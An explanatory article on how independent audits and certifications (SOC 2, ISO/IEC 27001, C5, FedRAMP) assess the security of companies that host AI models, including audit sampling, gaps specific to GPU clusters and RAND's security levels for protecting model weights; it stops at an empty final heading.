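# Third-party certification of security at companies that host and run AI models

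## What does it mean to certify the security of an AI host?

Certification means that an independent body examines how a company protects what it holds and states whether the company meets a named standard. In AI, the companies being certified are providers, which host or run AI models or rent out the computing power that others use to run them. Providers hold property that its owners cannot watch over. The most valuable is usually a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run it. Auditors had checked ordinary data centres and cloud services, mostly under two general schemes called SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for years before AI developers began renting them. AI providers now show their customers documents from the same schemes.

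In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models). SpaceX owns the data centre and also owns xAI, a competing developer, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The price for capacity at Colossus 1 and its sister site is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer that rents a cluster puts its model's weights on machines in another company's building, and ordinarily it cannot see which of the owner's employees can reach them, in person or over the network.

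The same worry had already caused a public argument about the largest clouds. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude to their cloud customers, the first two in many regions, and inferred that copies of the weights sat in many ordinary data centres. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could watch the cameras there or read entry logs that the host could not alter. With a senior executive's approval, Habryka argued, the host's staff would have almost unlimited time with the hardware, and a competent team could extract the weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its security requirements in every cloud environment, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro,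 hardware designed to keep every Amazon employee, however senior, out of customers' data, and to a review in which the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such hardware.

Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider a theft worth the risk within a year, so the disagreement was only partly about likelihood. Outsiders had almost no evidence to settle it. Anthropic offered assurances but withheld the details, for understandable reasons, and the only evidence from outside both the developer and the host was NCC Group's review.

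### Who controls what

"Host" covers several businesses. The large clouds (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) sell everything from bare servers to finished models. Specialist GPU clouds, called neoclouds, mostly rent out clusters as bare metal, meaning the customer gets whole physical servers that the provider's software doesn't divide up. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* describes this as their dominant business. Inference companies run models on machines they own or rent and sell the output through an API. A gateway such as OpenRouter gives customers a single account and passes each request to one of many inference companies. Data-centre landlords supply the building, power, cooling and physical security.

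Providers publish the division of duties as a "shared responsibility model". The *Shared Responsibility Model* of CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, makes the provider responsible for the data centres, hardware and network, and the client responsible for its applications, data and guest operating systems. In Verda's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the split depends on the service, which ranges from physical servers to managed model endpoints. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* adds a third party, the end user of whatever the client has built. The table combines these divisions; the rows for landlords and gateways are inferred from what those businesses sell.

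| What the customer buys | What the provider controls | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Space in a data centre | Building, entry, power, cooling | All machines and software |
| A bare-metal cluster | Hardware, firmware, the network between servers, physical security | Operating system, applications, user accounts, data |
| Virtual machines | Hardware, network, host operating system, the software that divides a server among customers | Guest operating system, firewall settings, applications, data |
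| A model behind an interface | Everything down from the software that serves the model | Prompts, account access, model settings |
| Access through a gateway | Routing of each request to an inference company | Prompts, account access, routing preferences |

The host and its customer share some security duties. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from GreenNode, a cloud provider that also serves models, lists container security and model endpoints as shared. When a duty is shared, each party can assume the other has done the work.

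Bare metal leaves the most security work to the customer. Cisco (2026) warns of this, though it sells security products to such customers. The leading developers choose bare metal anyway because it limits the operator's access. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), which covers tests of 32 clusters from 25 GPU clouds between April and July 2026, reports that these developers generally allow the cloud's staff read-only access. They have reason to insist on this, because on one tested cluster a single key belonging to the provider gave full administrator rights on every machine. Even a customer who controls the operating system can be exposed through the network cards, which in many AI clusters contain a small computer of their own that is not wiped when the server is wiped between customers.

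These businesses also rely on one another. A prompt can travel from a gateway to an inference company, which rents its GPUs from a cloud, which leases its building from a landlord, while the person who typed the prompt has a contract with only one of them. Nanos and colleagues found such a chain by accident. One of the clouds they tested separated its customers poorly, and they discovered that they were sharing its infrastructure with a prominent inference company that sold through OpenRouter. Any other tenant could have read that company's traffic with a trivial exploit. The company's customers could have audited both it and the gateway thoroughly and still missed the flaw, which was in the cloud's systems.

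### What there is to protect

RAND (2024), the policy research organisation, treats weights as the central asset because they condense everything that went into a model: data, algorithms and computing. The computing reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the computing to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

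During a long training run, developers save checkpoints, snapshots from which the run can resume after a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) stresses that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Checkpoints are kept in storage, where safeguards on the GPU servers don't protect them. The foundation also counts training data and proprietary algorithms as valuable assets. RAND considers training data harder to keep exclusive, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.

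AI hosts also handle customers' prompts, which may contain source code, medical questions or business plans. For a company that serves only openly published models, protecting prompts matters far more than protecting weights, because anyone can already download the weights.

The three properties at stake are secrecy, integrity and availability. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the computation. An intruder might poison a training run or alter a model's answers on their way to the user. Nanos and colleagues point out that a coding agent set to run commands without asking would carry out any commands the intruder had inserted. Availability means that the machines work when the customer needs them. At the Colossus price, a day's outage wastes about $41 million of rented capacity.

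### Why buyers cannot tell good from bad

*Security built for high-stakes AI*, a web page from the GPU cloud Fluidstack, displays badges for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, states that customers do not share clusters, and has buttons for requesting the reports behind the badges. Either a careful or a careless provider could publish a page like this.

George Akerlof described what happens in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, and *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applied the idea to security. Suppose a town has 200 used cars for sale, 100 good ones worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who know only the proportions will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. More generally, if a share *p* of the cars is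 good, buyers offer $1,000 + $2,000*p*, which reaches $3,000 only when every car is good.

AI hosting is prone to adverse selection for the same reason as the used-car market: buyers can't easily judge quality, so worse sellers can undercut better ones. Prompt patching, separate networks for each customer and a full wipe between tenants all add to the cost of a GPU-hour, but customers comparing quotes see only the higher price, not the added security. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem among developers of advanced AI, where careful firms pay for safety and less careful ones can make similar claims for less. The usual remedy is an outside check, which works to the extent that bad providers find it harder to pass than good ones do.

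*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, argues that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers, unlike the sellers in Akerlof's model, who know the quality of what they sell. It cites a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, concede that software vendors sometimes do not know how secure their own products are. The tests of GPU clouds give the argument some support. One provider gave Nanos and colleagues a login to a monitoring dashboard that showed another customer's machine. The dashboard used a key that could read the logs and performance data of every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The provider probably did not know about the flaw,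 since it gave the testers the login itself.

A provider can sincerely believe assurances that are wrong, so an audit may inform the provider as much as the buyer. Whether the provider is mistaken or dishonest, the buyer has the same difficulty judging its security. That difficulty continues after the contract is signed, because a provider can fall behind on patching without any customer noticing. Economists call this hidden action, and it is a reason to repeat checks.

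### Audits, certificates, ratings and accreditation

People in the industry use these words loosely. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary from ISO/IEC, sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the provider or a consultant under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a customer or a regulator acting for the public. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

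In an **audit**, the auditor gathers evidence and objectively evaluates how far the provider meets requirements fixed in advance. The provider can fail. Audits differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI developers and judge the upper two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The full audit report is most useful to readers who can follow the detail, such as large customers' security teams and insurers who must price the risk.

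A **certificate** is a third party's statement that the provider has met the requirements. Customers use certificates to screen suppliers, and regulators can accept them as evidence that a provider has met a legal duty, but a certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee. A SOC 2 report is, strictly speaking, an accountant's opinion on the provider's security controls (the specific safeguards it has in place), though many providers call it a certification.

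A **self-declaration** is a statement that a provider makes about its own security. Shared responsibility pages and most security web pages are self-declarations, and small customers often have little other evidence.

A **rating** grades providers on a scale so that customers and investors can compare them. The research firm SemiAnalysis, for which Nanos and colleagues ran their tests, tries out GPU clouds' machines and sorts the providers into tiers such as Gold and Bronze. It counts a missing SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate against a provider. When providers were slow to fix flaws, the testers told those providers' customers and investors. Other raters compute an outside-in rating, a score based only on what they can observe without the provider's cooperation. An insurer can use it to screen a company that has never agreed to a test.

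**Accreditation** is confirmation from an accreditation body that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Regulators depend on it when they accept certificates from certifiers they do not supervise themselves. It covers only the certifier, so customers learn nothing from it about any individual provider.

### Scope

Every audit has a scope, meaning the systems, sites, services and dates it covers. Suppose a company rents out GPUs in a Texas data center and holds a valid certificate for "the customer portal and billing platform, operated from the Dublin office". A competent, honest auditor found that the portal's passwords, backups and staff access all met the standard, but did not audit the GPU cluster, where customers' model weights are stored. The badge on the company's website would look the same if the audit had covered the cluster.

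A security result for one system does not necessarily apply to another, even at the same provider. Nanos and colleagues tested two separate environments in Microsoft's Azure cloud and found very different security results.

The gap can be widest where the seller does not own the machines. Vast.ai runs a marketplace for GPUs that sit in other companies' data centres. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai* that the company claims SOC 2 compliance for itself and states that many of the underlying data-centre firms comply with ISO 27001. They would have liked to know more about who those firms are, since customers generally see only a location. A customer about to put model weights on one of these machines would have to find out which firm operates it, ask that firm for its certificate, and check that the certificate lists the right building.

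## How do the standard security audits work?

A customer who asks a provider for proof of its security usually receives a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or both. Providers that sell to the US government may also hold a FedRAMP certification. The schemes differ in how closely the auditor examines the provider and how much of the result a customer can read.

### What happens in a SOC 2 engagement

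SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that only licensed accountants may sign. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes their criteria. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, said in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC work gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. She also objected to SOC 2 badges because they imply that every company with a report had the same examination.

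The provider first decides whether the audit will cover the whole company or only a subsidiary or division, both of which are allowed under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023). It then chooses among the five categories in that title. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, counts 61 criteria, 33 of them in Security, the only compulsory category. If a GPU cloud's report covers only Security, the auditor has not tested its uptime promises against the availability criteria.

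The criteria describe outcomes, and each provider designs its own controls meant to achieve them, so two clean SOC 2 reports can describe very different levels of protection. Under one criterion, for example, the provider must grant, change and remove access according to people's roles. One GPU cloud might meet it by requiring a manager to approve each grant of administrator access in advance. Another might issue access that expires after an hour. The criteria come with "points of focus", features that an auditor may consider, but Fitzgerald notes that providers do not have to satisfy each of them.

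Next the provider writes a description of its system, which becomes part of the report. AICPA (2025) publishes separate criteria for this description, nine of them according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019). The provider has to describe its main commitments to customers, its controls, and the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind the service. According to BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide*, it also has to disclose security incidents that resulted from badly designed or failing controls, or that otherwise caused a significant failure to keep its commitments. The provider's management first decides which incidents meet that test, so a description that lists none is weak evidence that the year had no serious incidents.

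Management also signs a written assertion that the controls meet the criteria. The accountant, who must be independent of the provider, then gives an opinion. MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants, sets out this order for all examinations of this kind. Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* describes the accountant's aim as "reasonable assurance" that the assertion is free from material misstatement. This means high confidence, but not certainty, that the assertion contains no error that would change a reader's decision.

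A **Type I** report covers a single date. The auditor checks that the description is accurate and that the controls would meet the criteria if they worked as designed. To check the manager's approval, the auditor might read the policy and follow one request through the system. For a **Type II** report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. New providers often start with a Type I report because they have no history to test.

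In a Type II engagement, the auditor can question staff, watch them work, inspect records or independently repeat a control. Questioning gives the weakest evidence, and KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide for people who read these reports, advises them to challenge any report that relies heavily on it. KPMG also warns about controls that the auditor tested only once. A single alert from a monitoring system shows that the system produces alerts, but not whether anyone dealt with the others. Similarly, an auditor may see on one day that the code repository requires a second reviewer for every change, but an engineer could have switched the rule off for the previous month.

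Many providers now use software that connects to their systems and collects evidence automatically. This can replace dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. But the software checks only what the provider has connected to it. In KPMG's example, a tool confirms that encryption is on for every database it monitors, and someone still has to check whether it monitors every relevant database.

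### What a sample of 25 can show

Auditors rarely have time to read every access request from a year, so they check a sample. Suppose a GPU cloud made 2,000 changes to administrator access that year. The auditor gets the list of changes, checks that it is complete, and picks 25 at random, a common sample size for a control that operates many times a day. For each one, the auditor looks for a manager's approval dated before the change.

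Let *r* be the share of all changes that broke the rule. The chance that one randomly chosen change is in order is 1 − *r*, and the chance that all *n* changes in the sample are in order is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The auditor therefore finds at least one violation with probability

P = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 5% of changes broke the rule, an auditor who samples 25 has about a 72% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95²⁵). If 1% did, the chance is about 22%, and the auditor would need to examine about 300 changes to raise it to 95%. The formula treats the picks as independent, which is close enough when the list of changes is much longer than the sample.

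A sample can also contain no violations even when the violation rate is fairly high. If 11% of the changes had broken the rule, a sample of 25 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

These odds are tolerable for routine lapses, because managers who are careless about approvals will be careless many times, and an auditor who misses the problem this year has another chance to find it next year. But an intruder may need only one unauthorised account. If one of the 2,000 changes created that account, a random sample of 25 has a 1.25% chance (25/2,000) of including that change.

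Even that figure assumes that the intruder's change is on the list the auditor samples from. If the list contains only approved requests, the sample cannot include an account created without a request. The auditor can avoid this problem by sampling from the system's own log of changes and looking for the matching requests, unless the intruder has altered the log. An attacker who steals an employee's working login makes no access change, so all 2,000 approvals could be in order while the attacker copies the weights.

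Sampling measures how consistently staff follow the provider's rules, not how well those rules would hold up against someone trying to get around them. A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, comes closer to measuring that, but a SOC 2 auditor does not have to attempt any attack.

### Exceptions, the opinion and other companies' controls

Suppose in 2 of the 25 cases the manager approved the change a week after it took effect. The auditor records an exception, and the provider can add a response. The auditor then considers whether another control makes up for the failure. For example, a quarterly review of everyone's access might have caught any account that should not exist, in which case the opinion can still be unqualified (clean). If the provider missed a criterion, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, meaning "satisfactory except for this". An adverse opinion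 means the failures were serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form a view.

Some controls never operate during the audit period. For example, a provider that had no serious incident never ran its incident procedure, so the auditor had no live case to test. The audit firm Schellman says auditors should explain such situations in the report, along with any effect on the opinion. Customers should look for this explanation, because emergency procedures are the controls most likely to have gone unused.

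Other controls are the customer's responsibility. The report lists these as "complementary user entity controls", and the provider designs its own controls assuming that customers carry them out. For example, a provider may restrict a cluster to authorised users but rely on each customer to revoke access for people who leave. The auditor doesn't check whether any customer does so.

Suppliers raise a similar problem. A provider can include a supplier's controls in its own audit or "carve out" the supplier. A report that carves out a supplier names the service and lists the controls that the provider assumes the supplier has. An inference company can therefore hold a clean report that excludes the cloud where its models run. To learn of a flaw like the one Nanos and colleagues found, a customer would also need the cloud's report, which would help only if the auditor had tested how the cloud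 kept its customers apart.

AICPA proposed a rewrite of the criteria in October 2026. Fitzgerald reports that the draft cuts them from 61 to 50, mostly by merging overlapping criteria in the Security category, which falls from 33 to 20. The draft adds criteria for recovery testing and data disposal. It also adds optional points of focus on AI, including data poisoning, prompt manipulation and the checking of outside AI models. AICPA is still preparing guidance on how to apply the criteria to AI components. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If AICPA adopts the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027.

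### ISO/IEC 27001

A SOC 2 auditor reports on individual controls. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for an information security management system, the routine a company uses to identify its risks, choose controls and correct failures. A company that passes an ISO/IEC 27001 audit gets a certificate.

The company sets the scope, assesses its risks and decides what to do about each one. It then writes a **statement of applicability**, which lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it left out any of the 93 reference controls in the standard's annex. For example, a cloud provider could leave out the control on outsourced development because it writes all its own software. The auditor can reject a poor justification, but the company decides how much risk to accept.

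The certification audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff, samples records and checks that the system works in practice. A major nonconformity, such as a missing required process, blocks the certificate until the company fixes it and the certifier verifies the fix. For a minor one, the company can present a plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and does a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

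An accredited certifier must follow international rules on the audit's stages, its length and the auditors' competence. The certifier first bases the length on the number of people who work within the audit's scope, then adjusts it for complexity and other factors, so a GPU cloud with 40 staff and 50,000 processors starts from a fairly short audit. National bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom, grant accreditation. Accreditation is voluntary in most places, and an unaccredited firm can issue a certificate that looks much the same.

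Germany's C5 catalogue, from the Federal Office for Information Security, combines features of both schemes. As in SOC 2, an accountant tests the provider's controls and issues a report, but the criteria are detailed and written for cloud services. The provider must also disclose where it processes data, which country's law applies and how it handles government requests for data, none of which a SOC 2 report has to include.

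### FedRAMP and its 20x reform

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, lets US agencies reuse one assessment of a cloud service instead of each commissioning its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization" because people confused its approval with an authorization to operate, which each agency grants separately. The new rules also replaced the three impact levels with four classes. Class A is for newcomers, and Classes B, C and D correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels.

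Two versions of the process now run side by side. The older one, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The provider explains in writing how it meets each control, and the old Moderate level has more than 300 of them. Traditionally, an assessor then tests the controls and makes a recommendation to the agency that sponsors the service. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report from a participant in the pilot of the newer version, 20x, argues that this manual process has struggled to keep up with cloud services. The evidence describes the system at one moment, and the system may change the next day.

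The newer version, FedRAMP 20x, replaces the written explanations with Key Security Indicators. AWS describes each indicator as a concrete, measurable outcome that the provider must demonstrate. For Class C, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking every indicator. For example, to show that all staff log in with a second factor, one script could query every account's settings and another could try to log in without the second factor. The provider supplies key parts of its documentation as JSON, a structured format that an agency's own software can read. The provider must have checked the whole package within the seven days before it applies, and a recognised assessor must have finished work within the previous three months.

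Automation removes the sampling problem for some questions. A script that reads every account will find a single account without two-factor authentication, which a sample of 25 would probably miss. But the provider writes and runs the scripts, so the assessor has to test them too. FedRAMP guidance divides the assessor's work into verification (whether the provider implemented what it documented) and validation (whether the implementation produces the intended result). It recommends checking whole populations where that answers the question, and sampling only where a full review is impossible or would add little.

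The assessor has also lost some authority. When FedRAMP carries out the official assessment itself, assessors no longer recommend for or against certification or write a separate assessment report, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. They give their findings to the provider, which keeps them in its own record, and they answer FedRAMP's questions alongside the provider. They must also verify that the provider has not changed the meaning of the findings. FedRAMP accepts only assessors it has recognised, and an assessor that loses this recognition twice cannot regain it (FedRAMP, 2026).

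By late 2026 the reform had passed the pilot stage, but few providers had completed the new process. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to providers generally in June, with applications opening on 3 August for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C. FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification on 2 November. Class D, for the most sensitive systems, did not yet exist under 20x. As of July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot it late in the year and open it in early 2027. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, with a grace period for services that already hold a certification, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027.

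A provider can apply for Class A, the lowest class, based on a SOC 2 Type II report, so a customer who has already read that report may learn little more from the certification.

FedRAMP requires more public disclosure of an assessment's scope than the other schemes do. Its *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers in Classes B to D to publish a list of services complete enough for potential customers to see which ones the assessment covers. With such a list, a customer of the Texas GPU company would have seen, without asking anyone, that its certificate covered only a portal and billing platform. FedRAMP's online marketplace also shows which outside services a product depends on and whether those are certified. Agencies get the detailed evidence through a controlled site, although providers may publish more of it if they think that is safe.

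| Scheme | Who signs | What the auditor tests | How long it lasts | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Licensed accountant | Design of the provider's controls on one date | No expiry, but it ages quickly | Usually a badge |
| SOC 2 Type II | Licensed accountant | Design and operation of the controls over a period | No expiry; customers expect a new report each year | Usually a badge; customers get the report under a confidentiality agreement |
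| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certifier, preferably accredited | Whether the management system works, with a sample of controls | Three years, with yearly visits | Often the certificate, with its scope |
| C5 | Accountant | Controls against a detailed cloud catalogue | No expiry; customers expect regular renewal | Usually a badge or summary |
| FedRAMP 20x, Class C | FedRAMP, using a recognised assessor's findings | Security outcomes, largely through automated checks | While the provider keeps reporting and passes repeat assessments | Marketplace entry, services covered, assessor's name |

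### How to read a report

A customer deciding whether to put model weights on a GPU cloud can learn the most from the full SOC 2 Type II report. The auditor's opinion comes near the front, but the later sections are more useful.

**Scope.** The system description should name the product the customer will use and the sites where it runs. The customer should also check which suppliers the provider has excluded from the audit ("carved out") and ask for their reports, starting with the data center operator's.

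An audit report covering the year to 31 March leaves eight months uncovered by the end of November. Providers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement. A report covering only three months deserves more caution than one covering a full year, because quarterly controls will have operated only once.

The report lists each control beside the auditor's test and its result. "Inquired of management" is weak evidence for a control that protects weights. "Inspected 25 access changes and the approval for each" is stronger evidence, and the customer can use the sample size of 25 in the formula above. KPMG notes that a thoughtful report with findings can be more informative than a clean one. An exception about late security training matters much less to this customer than one about administrator access to the cluster.

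The customer can look up the audit firm's licence with the state board of accountancy and ask when another firm last reviewed its work. Pawlicki described allegations that some software vendors draft boilerplate reports for accountants who did no testing. One warning sign is a report that would fit any company, with controls for laptops and office visitors but little about GPU servers or the network between them.

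An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not contain enough information for this kind of check, so the customer should ask for the statement of applicability and confirm that it is the version the certificate refers to. For a FedRAMP service, the marketplace entry shows the class, whether the certification dates from the 20x pilot, and whether the provider is under a corrective action plan.

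## What do standard audits miss when the asset is an AI model?

A provider can pass a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit even if the auditor never tests the parts of an AI cluster through which someone could steal or corrupt a model. The Foundation for American Innovation compared these and other common standards, including NIST SP 800-53, with the design of data centres that train the most advanced models. It concluded that the standards were not designed for that setting, though it considers them effective for ordinary corporate computing and still necessary for AI. The foundation read the standards but did not inspect audited sites, so the gaps it lists are things an auditor may leave untested, though a provider may still handle them well.

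### Six gaps in a training cluster

**Traffic inside the cluster.** Companies usually put their network defences at the boundary with the internet, where a firewall inspects traffic and blocks anything suspicious. During training, most data never crosses that boundary. Thousands of GPUs each process part of the training data and then exchange gradients, the corrections they have calculated for the model's weights. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, the GPUs can send up to 4 petabits per second between them. Passing that traffic through a firewall would badly slow training. Network cards also commonly move data directly between machines' memory, bypassing the operating system and any security software running on it. An auditor who finds a well-configured firewall at the boundary therefore learns little about how far an intruder could get from one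 compromised server.

**Management controllers.** A typical server contains a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the controller works independently of the server's operating system and can change how the server starts. An intruder on the network that links the controllers could reach every machine in the cluster, even if the provider protects the operating systems well. The draft recommends guarding that network as strictly as the provider's most powerful systems. A SOC 2 auditor who samples 25 access changes might draw all of them from the ordinary login system and never check who holds the controllers' passwords.

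Firmware is the built-in software that starts and runs a component. An AI server has firmware in its GPUs, network cards and storage controllers as well as on its motherboard. According to Guo and Tomlinson, malicious firmware can survive after the provider reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disks. A provider could show an auditor a perfect record of operating-system patches for a server whose firmware an attacker controls. Buyers have little power to demand better firmware, because few companies make AI hardware.

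Developers need to save checkpoints often because some hardware in the largest clusters fails every day, or even every hour. Each checkpoint is another copy of the model that a thief could take, and an attacker who alters one also changes the model from which training resumes. The foundation found that existing standards do not adequately cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company assesses its own risks, so it could class checkpoints as routine backups and still get a certificate.

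**Monitoring.** Security teams often look for theft by recording network traffic and searching it for unusual patterns, but a training cluster may move data too fast for this. When an alarm does go off, disconnecting the suspicious server can halt a training run that has lasted for weeks. Sabotage can also look like a hardware fault, since some defective chips return wrong results without an error message. The foundation adds that the industry has no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering. A provider's incident plan may therefore leave them out, and an auditor who only checks that the plan exists may not notice.

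**Emanations.** Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and its power use varies with the work it does. A well-equipped attacker nearby can sometimes recover data from either. Metal shielding and filtered power supplies reduce the risk, but the foundation found that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of this protection outside classified facilities. This matters mainly to providers that expect attacks from foreign intelligence agencies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are.

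### Shared clusters and inference

The foundation studied only single-owner, single-tenant data centres that train models. Many providers rent machines to several customers or run finished models for the public, and Guo and Tomlinson cover both. The table draws on their analysis and, for points they do not address, on how these services work.

| Gap | Cluster shared by several customers | Service that runs finished models |
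|---|---|---|
| Traffic inside the cluster | Worse, because one network carries data from several customers | Smaller, because prompts and answers cross the boundary, where the provider can inspect them |
| Management controllers | Worse, because a customer may attack them from a rented server | Much the same |
| Firmware | Worse, because tampering can outlast one rental and affect the next customer | Much the same |
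| Checkpoints | Much the same for customers who train models | Fewer checkpoints, but copies of the finished weights on many machines |
| Monitoring | Harder, because customers want their data kept private | Lower volume, but some theft looks like normal use |
| Emanations | Possibly worse if other companies use the building | Matters only if the weights or prompts are secret |

Bare-metal rental makes the firmware gap more serious. Guo and Tomlinson note that attacks on the software that starts a server become feasible when the attacker has full access to the machine, and bare-metal customers rent that access. Sharing hardware also creates risks that a single-tenant training centre does not have. If the provider fails to clear a GPU's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left there. Customers who share a server normally work inside separate containers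 or virtual machines, but a malicious customer may break out and reach another customer's data.

On a service that runs finished models, an attacker can copy much of a model's ability without accessing its weights. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends many prompts and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. Every request may look legitimate. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging prompts and answers to detect such attacks, but the provider must then protect the logs too, because they contain customers' private data.

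That conflict is part of what they call a three-way "trust dilemma". Customers want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the operator wants assurance that neither brings in malicious code. A single audit report might satisfy one party but not the others. For example, if an auditor confirmed that the operator scans every customer's workload for malware, that would reassure the operator's insurer but worry a customer with secret weights.

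NIST published the draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling and staff to separate work. Guo and Tomlinson wrote it as groundwork for later guidelines. It describes threats and possible defences but has no list of controls, so an auditor could not certify a provider against it.

### No common AI baseline in SOC 2

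Auditors could close some of these gaps under the current SOC 2 criteria, which are broad enough to cover checkpoint storage and management controllers but do not require auditors to test either one. Two clean reports can therefore cover different assets as well as different controls. Under the criterion on role-based access, one inference company's auditor might check who can read the weight files on the serving machines, while another's might check who can open the customer database and the payroll system. A buyer who saw only the two companies' SOC 2 badges could not tell which auditor had checked access to the weights.

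A provider can pay for a wider examination, such as the "SOC 2+" report that Schellman describes, which adds the 38 controls in the annex of ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI. Schellman's examples of these controls are impact assessments, data for AI systems and responsible use. The controls concern how a company governs its AI, so a provider could meet all of them and still leave its management controllers exposed.

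Auditors can also assess an AI system against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A practitioner quoted there says most people then present the results in a short summary modelled on a SOC report. Buyers may therefore compare documents that look alike but are based on different criteria.

AICPA's proposed rewrite of the criteria would not create a common minimum either, because its points of focus on AI are optional.

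### Ranking security by attacker

A SOC 2 report covers whether a provider's controls worked, but not which attackers they would stop. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest kind of attacker a system should be able to resist.

| Level | Strongest attacker the system should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
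| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

To decide which safeguards belong at each level, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The experts rated each kind of attacker's chance of success with each method against an average technology company with only basic security, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). In general, safeguards against a method start at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker kinds of attacker but higher for state agencies, so a provider needs defences against those eight only if it aims for SL4 or SL5.

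The scores roughly summarize expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states. RAND warns that its estimates may be too low because most state operations never become public. The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a provider could meet a high level and still be vulnerable to an attacker who wants to poison a training run or shut down a service.

No SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 result corresponds to a RAND security level. A customer worried about criminals might reasonably ask for evidence that a provider meets SL3, but the provider's SOC 2 report would not be enough. The customer would have to compare the controls in that report with RAND's list, and the report might not include some of the most important ones.

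### The SL5 Standard

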